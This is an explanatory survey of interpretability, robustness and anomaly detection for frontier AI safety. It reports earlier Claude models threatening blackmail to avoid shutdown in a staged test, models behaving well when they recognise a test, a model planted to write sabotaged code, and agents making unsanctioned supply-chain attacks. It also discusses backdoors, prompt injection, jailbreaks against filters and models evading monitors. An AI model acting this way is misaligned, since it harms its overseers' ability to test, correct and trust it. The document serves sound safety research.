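# Mechanistic interpretability, adversarial robustness and anomaly detection as mitigations for frontier AI risks

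## The three research areas and the risks they address

Mechanistic interpretability, adversarial robustness and anomaly detection are three areas of machine-learning research relevant to AI safety. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model, or a safeguard around it, keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. Anomaly detection learns what normal cases look like and flags those that differ, without needing examples of what it is meant to find. Researchers and governments often name these areas as priorities for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, in the hope that each can serve as a mitigation, a measure that reduces the likelihood or severity of a harm. Regulators and companies deciding how far to rely on them for this have evidence of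 very uneven quality.

### Training, weights and activations

A frontier model consists of many billions of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the input text. Engineers write the program, and training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. An optimiser compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Post-training then teaches the model to act as an assistant, which includes refusing some requests.

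During training, nobody writes a rule for adding two numbers or spotting a bug. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a programmer can often find the faulty lines and patch them. A trained network has no such lines, and its parts do not separate neatly into modules. It can also pick up abilities that its developers never set out to teach. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, became able to do arithmetic as they grew larger, without being explicitly taught. More recently, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of patterns inside the company's Claude models, each tied to a word, that the model uses for reasoning it never writes out. These patterns emerged in training and were not designed by engineers.

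A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while turning input text into output text, change with each input. Anyone who holds the weights can record the activations exactly (white-box access), while an ordinary user sees only the input and output text (black-box access). Interpreting the activations is harder than recording them, because a person can't tell what a list of several thousand numbers means just by reading it.

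### Four kinds of harm

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to do harm. Developers train their models to refuse the worst requests, so misuse of a frontier model often begins with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it should refuse.

In hijacking, someone attacks the model without the user's involvement. One route is prompt injection, in which the attacker takes over the model's behaviour by hiding instructions in material it reads while in use, such as a web page or an email. Another is a backdoor, behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off. The attacker has to plant it before the model goes into use, for instance by doctoring the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock on a building that works properly for nearly everybody but opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

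Misalignment can cause harm without an attacker, because the model itself pursues something its developer did not intend. The hard case is a model that hides its misalignment by behaving well whenever somebody is checking.

The remaining risk is ordinary failures that nobody thought to test for. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or Spanish. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) traced this to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language. The failure was fairly harmless, but no list of dangers drawn up in advance would have included it.

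### Interpretability: a test that the model recognises

Anthropic tests its models in staged situations before release. In one of them, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never does, but this is reassuring only if the model processed the scene as real, which is uncertain.

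To find out, researchers at Anthropic examined the model's activations with a tool that lists the words tied to whichever patterns are active at a given moment. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the list already included "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then switched off the patterns associated with recognising a test and reran the scenario. This time the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Switching off those patterns may have affected more than the model's recognition of the test, so the result suggests only that the good behaviour may have depended partly on that recognition. Even that possibility weakens such tests as evidence of safety.

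Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model states it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a second tool, which turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, another copy rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close match. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions contained signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned being tested. They contained such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for training.

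Nobody can directly observe what a model takes a situation to be, so these percentages cannot be checked against known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them indirectly by rewriting test inputs to make them more realistic. Signs of awareness became rarer, as would be expected if the tool detects something real. The descriptions also contain fabrications, such as quotations that do not appear in the quoted text, so the researchers read them for recurring themes and look for confirmation by other methods.

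The problem seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, highlights a figure that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, internal readings linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. (This is a different measure from the 16% and 26% above, so the figures are not comparable.) Yet Anthropic gave little or no estimate of which way the awareness pushed the model's behaviour, or how strongly, and cheema objects that readers therefore cannot tell how far to discount the company's safety assessment. Interpretability detected the problem here but has not yet shown how the model would behave in real use.

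### Robustness: a filter and a determined user

Filters matter more as the abilities they restrict grow, and in 2026 those abilities grew quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through an earlier network, which was small and weakly defended. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By 1 December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network yet in every completed run, although the network's builders had not deliberately included a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost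 of $168, and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, at $429.

Zorz (2026) reports two caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders to respond to an intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

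AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns against reading the results as a measure of the models in public use. The results show how much depends on the safeguards, which a user who wants this kind of help from a public model has to get past. One common form is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks the harmful ones.

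Suppose such a classifier stops 99% of harmful requests, and a user tries 500 versions of the same request. If each version had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.99^500, or a little over 99%. This estimate is rough, because real attempts are not independent and a company can close the account long before the 500th try. But it shows why an average over ordinary traffic is a poor guide to adversarial robustness, since an attacker keeps looking for exceptions and needs to find only one.

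Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks. They were more hopeful about systems that outsiders can only query, where the developer may be able to defend against an attacker who gets few or no tries. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that keeps its weights private and monitors user accounts, but not for one that publishes its weights.

### Anomaly detection: an alarm for what nobody foresaw

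Anomaly detection is meant to catch dangerous model behaviour that nobody has yet thought to test for. Such behaviour can follow a harmless request, so a filter for harmful requests would not stop it. AISI came across unsanctioned agent behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation and published an incident report on it (an agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools). In September 2026 it also reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will go on to install. AISI found these attacks with an evaluation built for the purpose, after somebody had already thought of the danger.

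A company that runs coding agents could use anomaly detection to flag unusual runs without specifying in advance which dangers it is looking for. It would record many ordinary runs, including the files the agents open, the machines they contact and perhaps their activations, and fit a statistical model of what is usual. It would then score each new run by how far it departs from that model and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

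A detector's true positive rate and false positive rate depend on the chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. A lower threshold raises both. The alarm's usefulness also depends on the base rate, which is how common bad cases are among all the cases examined. If 100 of a million runs are dangerous, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 dangerous runs but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

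People who get frequent false alarms stop reading them. Hendrycks and colleagues called this alarm fatigue and asked for detectors that miss little and rarely raise false alarms. They acknowledged that this goal was far off in 2021, when detectors for large images could not reliably flag even pure random noise.

### Where each area can help

| Risk | Mechanistic interpretability | Adversarial robustness | Anomaly detection |
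|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Some help: activations may reveal harmful intent in a request | Main use: refusals and filters that hold against jailbreaks | Some help with new kinds of misuse; none where misuse resembles ordinary work |
| Hijacking by third parties | Some help: activations may reveal an injected instruction or a backdoor | Main use: models and filters that resist injected instructions | Some help: an agent that suddenly changes course stands out |
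| Hidden misalignment | Main use: evidence that does not depend on what the model writes | Nothing directly, since there is no outside attacker | Nothing if the misaligned behaviour is already part of the "normal" |
| Unforeseen failure | Helps to find the cause afterwards | Nothing directly | Main use: a warning without a description of the failure |

Some of these entries rest on actual readings of a model's internal patterns. For instance, when Claude processed search results containing a prompt injection, Anthropic found "injection" and "fake" among the words tied to the model's active patterns. This is far from a working defence, which would also have to act on the reading before the model acts.

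The entry for robustness against hidden misalignment has an exception, because a capable model might try to evade its monitor, which would then need adversarial robustness just as a filter does. Hendrycks and colleagues made a related argument about training, that a model optimised against a learned measure of good behaviour will tend to find the measure's errors, much as an attacker would.

Anomaly detection relies on examples of normal behaviour as a baseline. If the model already had a hidden goal when these examples were collected, the detector learns to treat the effects of that goal as normal. Anomaly detection is better suited to finding backdoors, provided that the trigger never appeared while the examples were being collected.

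### From "Concrete Problems" to "Unsolved Problems"

Research in these three areas began before they were grouped together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, and it illustrates five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (side effects), or cover up a mess so that it can't see it (reward hacking). It might need more human feedback than anyone has time to give (scalable oversight), try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift).

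"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses distributional shift and lists anomaly detection among the fields that might help a system recognize when its inputs differ from its training data. Near the end, under "related problems", the paper gives one line each to attacks on AI systems, understanding their inner workings, and misuse. A footnote distinguishes attacks on someone else's AI, such as a criminal fooling a face-recognition system, from misuse, such as a criminal training his own hacking system.

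Five years later, a paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 paper, divided the field into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It gave attackers a more central place, treating adversarial robustness as a separate problem from robustness to rare events. Research at the time typically assumed that an attacker could alter an input only very slightly, and the paper urged researchers to look beyond this case. A malware writer, for example, has no reason to keep a program similar to a harmless one as long as it evades the detector. Under monitoring, the paper listed anomaly detection first and also included inspecting models for backdoors and for abilities that developers had not noticed.

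*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the focus as widening from alignment and robustness to include monitoring and systemic effects. Neither agenda groups interpretability, robustness and anomaly detection together, and later policy documents, including the US AI Action Plan, set out their own lists.

The 2021 paper also suggested testing detection methods by planting a hidden flaw in a model and checking whether the method finds it. Anthropic's researchers did this in both of their 2026 studies. One of their models had learned to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, where its output looked unremarkable, the words tied to its active patterns included "secretly" and "fraud".

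## What can be proved about detection and robustness

Some limits on monitors and safeguards follow from arithmetic and hold for any model. Others come from theorems about idealised models, and how far they apply to a real model depends on how closely it matches the idealised one.

### Rare events

Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 9 of the 10. It also flags about 10,000 harmless runs, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reading them all takes more than 800 hours, a day's work for about a hundred people.

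A second check, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, could then screen every flagged run. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, about 8 harmful runs and 100 false alarms would remain, which would take nine hours to read. The second check would miss roughly one harmful run per day that the first detector had caught.

The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. Here the starting odds are one to a million. The first detector multiplies them by 900 and the second by 90, which together bring them to about 1 to 12. Reaching even odds would take a factor of a million. Since no true positive rate can exceed 100%, a monitor whose alarms are mostly real needs a false positive rate below the base rate, which here is about one in a million.

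Testers need about 3 million harmless runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this standard. Companies have plenty of harmless runs but few known harmful ones. A detector that catches 10 out of 10 known harmful cases could still have a true positive rate as low as 74%, at the same confidence level. Testers can stage more cases, but the results apply to real harm only as far as the staged cases resemble it.

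The second check also helps much less if both detectors wrongly flag the same runs. Authorised security testing, for example, looks a lot like an attack. If the second check cleared only half of the first detector's false alarms, 5,000 would remain.

### Layers of safeguards

In that scheme, someone reviews a run only if both detectors flag it. By contrast, any one of several safeguards against misuse can usually block a request, so an attack has to get past them all. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If every attack that gets past one safeguard also gets past the others, 10% get through, the same as with a single safeguard.

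Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss can greatly increase the share of attacks that get through. Suppose that 1% of attacks beat all three safeguards and that failures on the remaining attacks are independent. Then about 1.1% of attacks get through, compared with 0.1% if all failures were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the share only to about 1.0%. An attacker who finds an attack that beats every safeguard can also reuse it, so these averages understate the risk.

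Testers can measure how often safeguards fail together only by running the same attacks against all of them. Shared failures seem more likely when the safeguards are similar, for instance filters trained on the same examples, which is a reason to combine different kinds, such as a text filter and a probe (a small classifier trained on activations). Extra safeguards can also block more of ordinary users' harmless requests. Three safeguards that each wrongly block 1% of these requests may together block almost 3%.

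### Certified robustness

A certificate is a guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit, whereas a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved such a guarantee for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let p_A be the winning label's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's. Then no change to the image smaller than

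R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. The size of a change here is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The guarantee holds because an attacker who shifts the image by a distance δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote shares cannot change much for any classifier. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to Φ(a − δ/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(b + δ/σ), where a = Φ⁻¹(p_A) and b = Φ⁻¹(p_B). The two shares are equal when δ = σ(a − b)/2, which is R.

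On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier that was both correct and certified on 49% of images against any change smaller than 0.5. That is a small distance. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value of one pixel by half its range, or change all 150,528 values in an image of the usual size by about 0.0013 each, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Adding more noise can extend the radius but also makes the copies harder to classify.

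The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, since the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample. It also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applied the same procedure to images that attackers had altered, and certified regions around them where the smoothed classifier always gives the same wrong answer.

Smoothing suits text poorly because the distance between texts is a poor guide to meaning. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. Versions of smoothing for text delete or replace words at random and certify an answer against changes to a limited number of words, but someone writing a jailbreak can rewrite the entire request. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes efforts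 to certify regions with shapes other than the ball that ordinary noise gives, but the set of all wordings of a harmful request is not a region around any one known input. The voting used in smoothing also requires a fixed set of labels, so smoothing could apply to a safeguard classifier's output but not directly to a model's open-ended reply.

### Limits on filters outside the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter is good enough.

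Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it guards and must let innocent prompts through. The filter's designers may query the model while training the filter, but the filter lacks full access to the model's weights when in use. Ball and colleagues constructed a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones.

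The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, messages that a sender can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computing to open. In the classic version, opening the puzzle means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. The sender knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one by one. A locked message looks random, so it can replace the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to recover the message from the prompt and open it, but the faster filter finishes too soon to do so.

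Even slower filters fail if the model cooperates with the malicious user. When the two share a secret key, or the user has the model's public key, no filter that runs in polynomial time can succeed (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, the usual definition of feasible). Letting the filter rewrite prompts as well as reject them does not always help. Ball and colleagues derived this last result from watermarks (hidden marks in generated text) that survive the permitted edits.

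Their theorem on output filters applies to filters with more computing power than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. An output filter is easy to build when the harm is plain from the text. The model in the main theorem answers the hidden request openly, so an output filter could catch some of what the prompt filter missed.

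These theorems all prove that a troublesome model exists, but none shows that any deployed model behaves this way. The model in the main proof is designed to look for locked messages and obey them, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, thieves took over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the theorems. But Ball and colleagues' conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety holds only if safety means a guarantee for every possible model. A filter without that guarantee may still stop most of the people who try to misuse a real model.

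The theorems also do not rule out detection by monitors that read activations. Once the model has decoded a hidden message, its computation must contain some trace of the message, but the proof does not show that a probe would find it.

### When a planted trigger can be detected

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, studied a defender who has a complete description of the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set the problem up as a game:

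1. The attacker picks a function f, standing for the clean model, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

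The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike. The defender also judges one input at a time, because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that attackers can plant backdoors that no feasible inspection of the model alone will reveal.

With unlimited computing, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of possible functions is. This is measured by its VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a quantity proportional to dε, or one half if that is larger. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1/d.

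The defender's winning strategy is to sample random inputs, record the outputs, and learn a fresh function from these examples alone. If the trigger is rare, the sample probably contains no altered input, so the fresh function tends to give the clean answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. For d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the bound in the proof gives a winning chance of about 98.5%. Rarer triggers are easier to catch, but the general strategy takes exponential time, and relearning a frontier model for each suspicious input is infeasible.

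Polynomial-time defenders still succeed on any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing on polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of logic gates that can represent any feasible computation. The proof of this second result uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. According to the blog post *Obfuscation* (2026), this hides the code but not the data.

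Nobody could scramble a frontier model this way today. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes the overhead of the most conservative constructions as "galactic", and newer lattice-based ones have much less overhead but are still not practical to run. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in the looser sense of being very hard to reverse-engineer.

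The results are more hopeful for decision trees, which answer by following a path of yes-or-no questions about the input to an endpoint, or leaf. To change the answer on only a tiny fraction of inputs, the attacker needs a very long path. For example, if a tree has 1,000 leaves and a backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion, the trigger's path must contain about 20 questions or more in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. A random input has a path that long in the clean tree less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender can detect the trigger just by counting the questions on its path.

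Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to neural networks. It flags outputs that a model produces by a different internal process than it uses on trusted data. But a simple version that examines each gate separately can fail even on small logical formulas. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight on random data, so no single gate does anything unusual when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event, which suggests that a detector may need to find the right description of a computation to recognise an anomaly.

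This theory is ultimately meant to help us understand models that behave well in training and badly elsewhere. By analogy, f is a cooperative model, f* is a model that only appears cooperative, and the trigger is an input on which f* stops cooperating. The analogy is imperfect because nothing in training forces the bad behaviour to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Relearning is also a doubtful remedy when learning caused the problem. But a developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. It is still an open question whether that is enough to make detection feasible.

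### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The impossibility results assume that certain problems are hard, and one well-known hardness assumption was proved false in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm refutes it because its exponent is of order n log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation by an internal Claude model, also with a machine-checked proof.

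| Result | What the defender has | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt filter much faster than the model works | The prompt | Time-lock puzzles |
| No efficient prompt filter works if model and user share a secret key | The prompt | One-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| No efficient prompt filter works if the model has a public key | The prompt and the public key | Public-key encryption |
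| No efficient output filter works where harm is hard to recognise | The prompt and the output | Time-lock puzzles |
| No efficient defender detects triggers in general circuits | The full model and the input | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| A defender with unlimited computing detects rare enough triggers | The full model and the input | None |
| A fast defender detects triggers in decision trees | The full model and the input | None |

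None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they all still hold. The cryptographic ones require that no polynomial-time attack exists or, for time-lock puzzles, that nobody can open a puzzle much earlier than intended, and the new algorithms are very far from polynomial time. Fortnow adds that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The algorithm also has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

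The refutation's closest connection to these theorems is through lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind much of the newer cryptography. Cryptographers can build time-lock puzzles from repeated squaring or from a version of Learning With Errors, a lattice problem about recovering a secret from slightly inaccurate equations. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, researchers have used OpenAI's result to devise slightly faster attacks on lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) also covers a separate quantum attack on structured lattices. Against current standards, that attack would require vastly more resources than older ones, and Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices. More generally, Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond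 Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break the systems built on it.

If every problem whose solutions are easy to check could also be solved efficiently (P = NP), one-way functions would not exist and these impossibility results would lose their basis. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), believes that P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine.

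### Proofs about a particular network

A proof about one trained network needs no hardness assumption, but it can be too long to carry out. The simplest way to prove how often a network is right is to run it on every input. A network trained to output the largest of four integers from 1 to 64 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this method.

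In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used tasks of this kind to test whether understanding a network shortens the proof. Their networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models, reduced to a single attention layer. Attention sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Suppose a researcher thinks that attention favours larger numbers and that the network copies whichever number gets the most attention. Checking the first claim requires comparing only 4,096 pairs of numbers, instead of running the network on every combination of four.

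*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A faithful explanation gives a figure close to the real accuracy with little computation. If the explanation is mistaken, the guarantee is still true but weak. The figure therefore also measures the explanation's quality, which is valuable because a plausible explanation of a network can easily be wrong.

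Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to shorter proofs, though they call the evidence preliminary. They could not do much to shorten the part about what the attention layer copies. The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small differences between the explanation and the actual weights that follow no pattern. A strict proof must allow for the possibility that these differences all push towards a wrong answer, and the allowances compound as the calculation proceeds. They suggest estimating the typical effect instead, but that would give up the strict guarantee.

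Their networks also lacked two standard parts of a language model: MLP layers, which process each token separately, and normalisation, which keeps activations within a workable range. "Evaluating Explanations" cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. These networks are still far simpler than a frontier model.

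AI systems that write machine-checked proofs, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did for 3-SAT, might do much of the proof-writing. They would still need an exact statement to prove. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" is exact, but nobody has defined "gives no meaningful help with a cyberattack" as precisely.

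## Laboratory studies of reading a model's internals

A strict proof has to account for every weight in a network. Researchers who study frontier models usually settle for explanations that accurately predict, for example, which inputs will activate a pattern or how altering the pattern will change the output. Most of their methods examine the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers that a transformer keeps for each token. Every layer reads these numbers and adds to them, and the model computes its next token from the final values. The MLP layers make their additions through neurons, each of which computes one number from the stream and adds an update in proportion to that number.

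### Superposition

Many neurons seem to stand for several concepts, which makes models harder to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a well-known example from an image-recognition network, a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have usually explained them by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

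Suppose a model has to store three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is cos 120°, or −0.5. The model stores the active features by adding their arrows. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow and applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

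| Active features (each at strength 1) | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, it is recovered perfectly. If two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active together. If each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. Interference also shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of around 1/64, so a stream of that size can hold far more than 4,096 features.

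If a model stores its features this way, a reader can learn little from any single number in the stream and has to find the directions that represent the features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find these directions. It takes an activation x, rewrites it as a much longer list f in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

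f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts W_e, b_e, W_d and b_d over a huge number of recorded activations to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the copy. ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the entries of f, so every active entry adds to the loss, and training drives most entries to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer active entries but makes the copy less accurate. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is that feature's strength.

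In the example above, an autoencoder that used the three arrows as the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d would recover any single feature exactly. Training with the penalty makes the recovered strength slightly too small. For one feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2, f is 0.9. Some later designs avoid this shrinkage by fixing the number of active features instead of penalising their size.

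Training does not label the directions it finds. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly, proposes a label, and checks whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new passages. Labels based only on the strongest examples can miss what the feature does in other passages. The list of features can also lack one that matters, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention gaps in coverage that are hard to predict. The copy x̂ is never perfect, and the explanation omits whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

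### Probes and a disappointing test

A probe is a classifier that predicts one thing from a model's activation, such as whether the user has harmful intent. The simplest probe computes σ(w·x + b), where x is the activation and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Researchers record activations on labelled examples and fit w and b so that the output is near 1 for one label and near 0 for the other. Running the trained probe takes one dot product per activation.

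A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned a feature that was correlated with the label in the training examples, such as topic or tone. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could score very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss real strategic deception. The usual safeguard is to test the probe on data that differ from its training examples.

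Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, used a test of this kind to assess how useful they were. The team compared a classifier built from a few interpretable features with an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks of a kind absent from the training examples. The team expected the feature-based classifier to generalize better to these jailbreaks because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

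In results published in March 2025, the team found the opposite. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to a single autoencoder feature could not fit even its training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations x̂ also did worse than one on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoders had discarded information relevant to harmful intent.

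Google DeepMind reports similarly poor results on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. DeepMind still values sparse autoencoders for finding things researchers weren't looking for, such as signs that a model distinguishes people it knows facts about from people it doesn't. The team thinks researchers who already know what to look for do better to collect a dataset for it. Other groups kept developing the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June, for example, described autoencoders that work on averages over a whole conversational turn.

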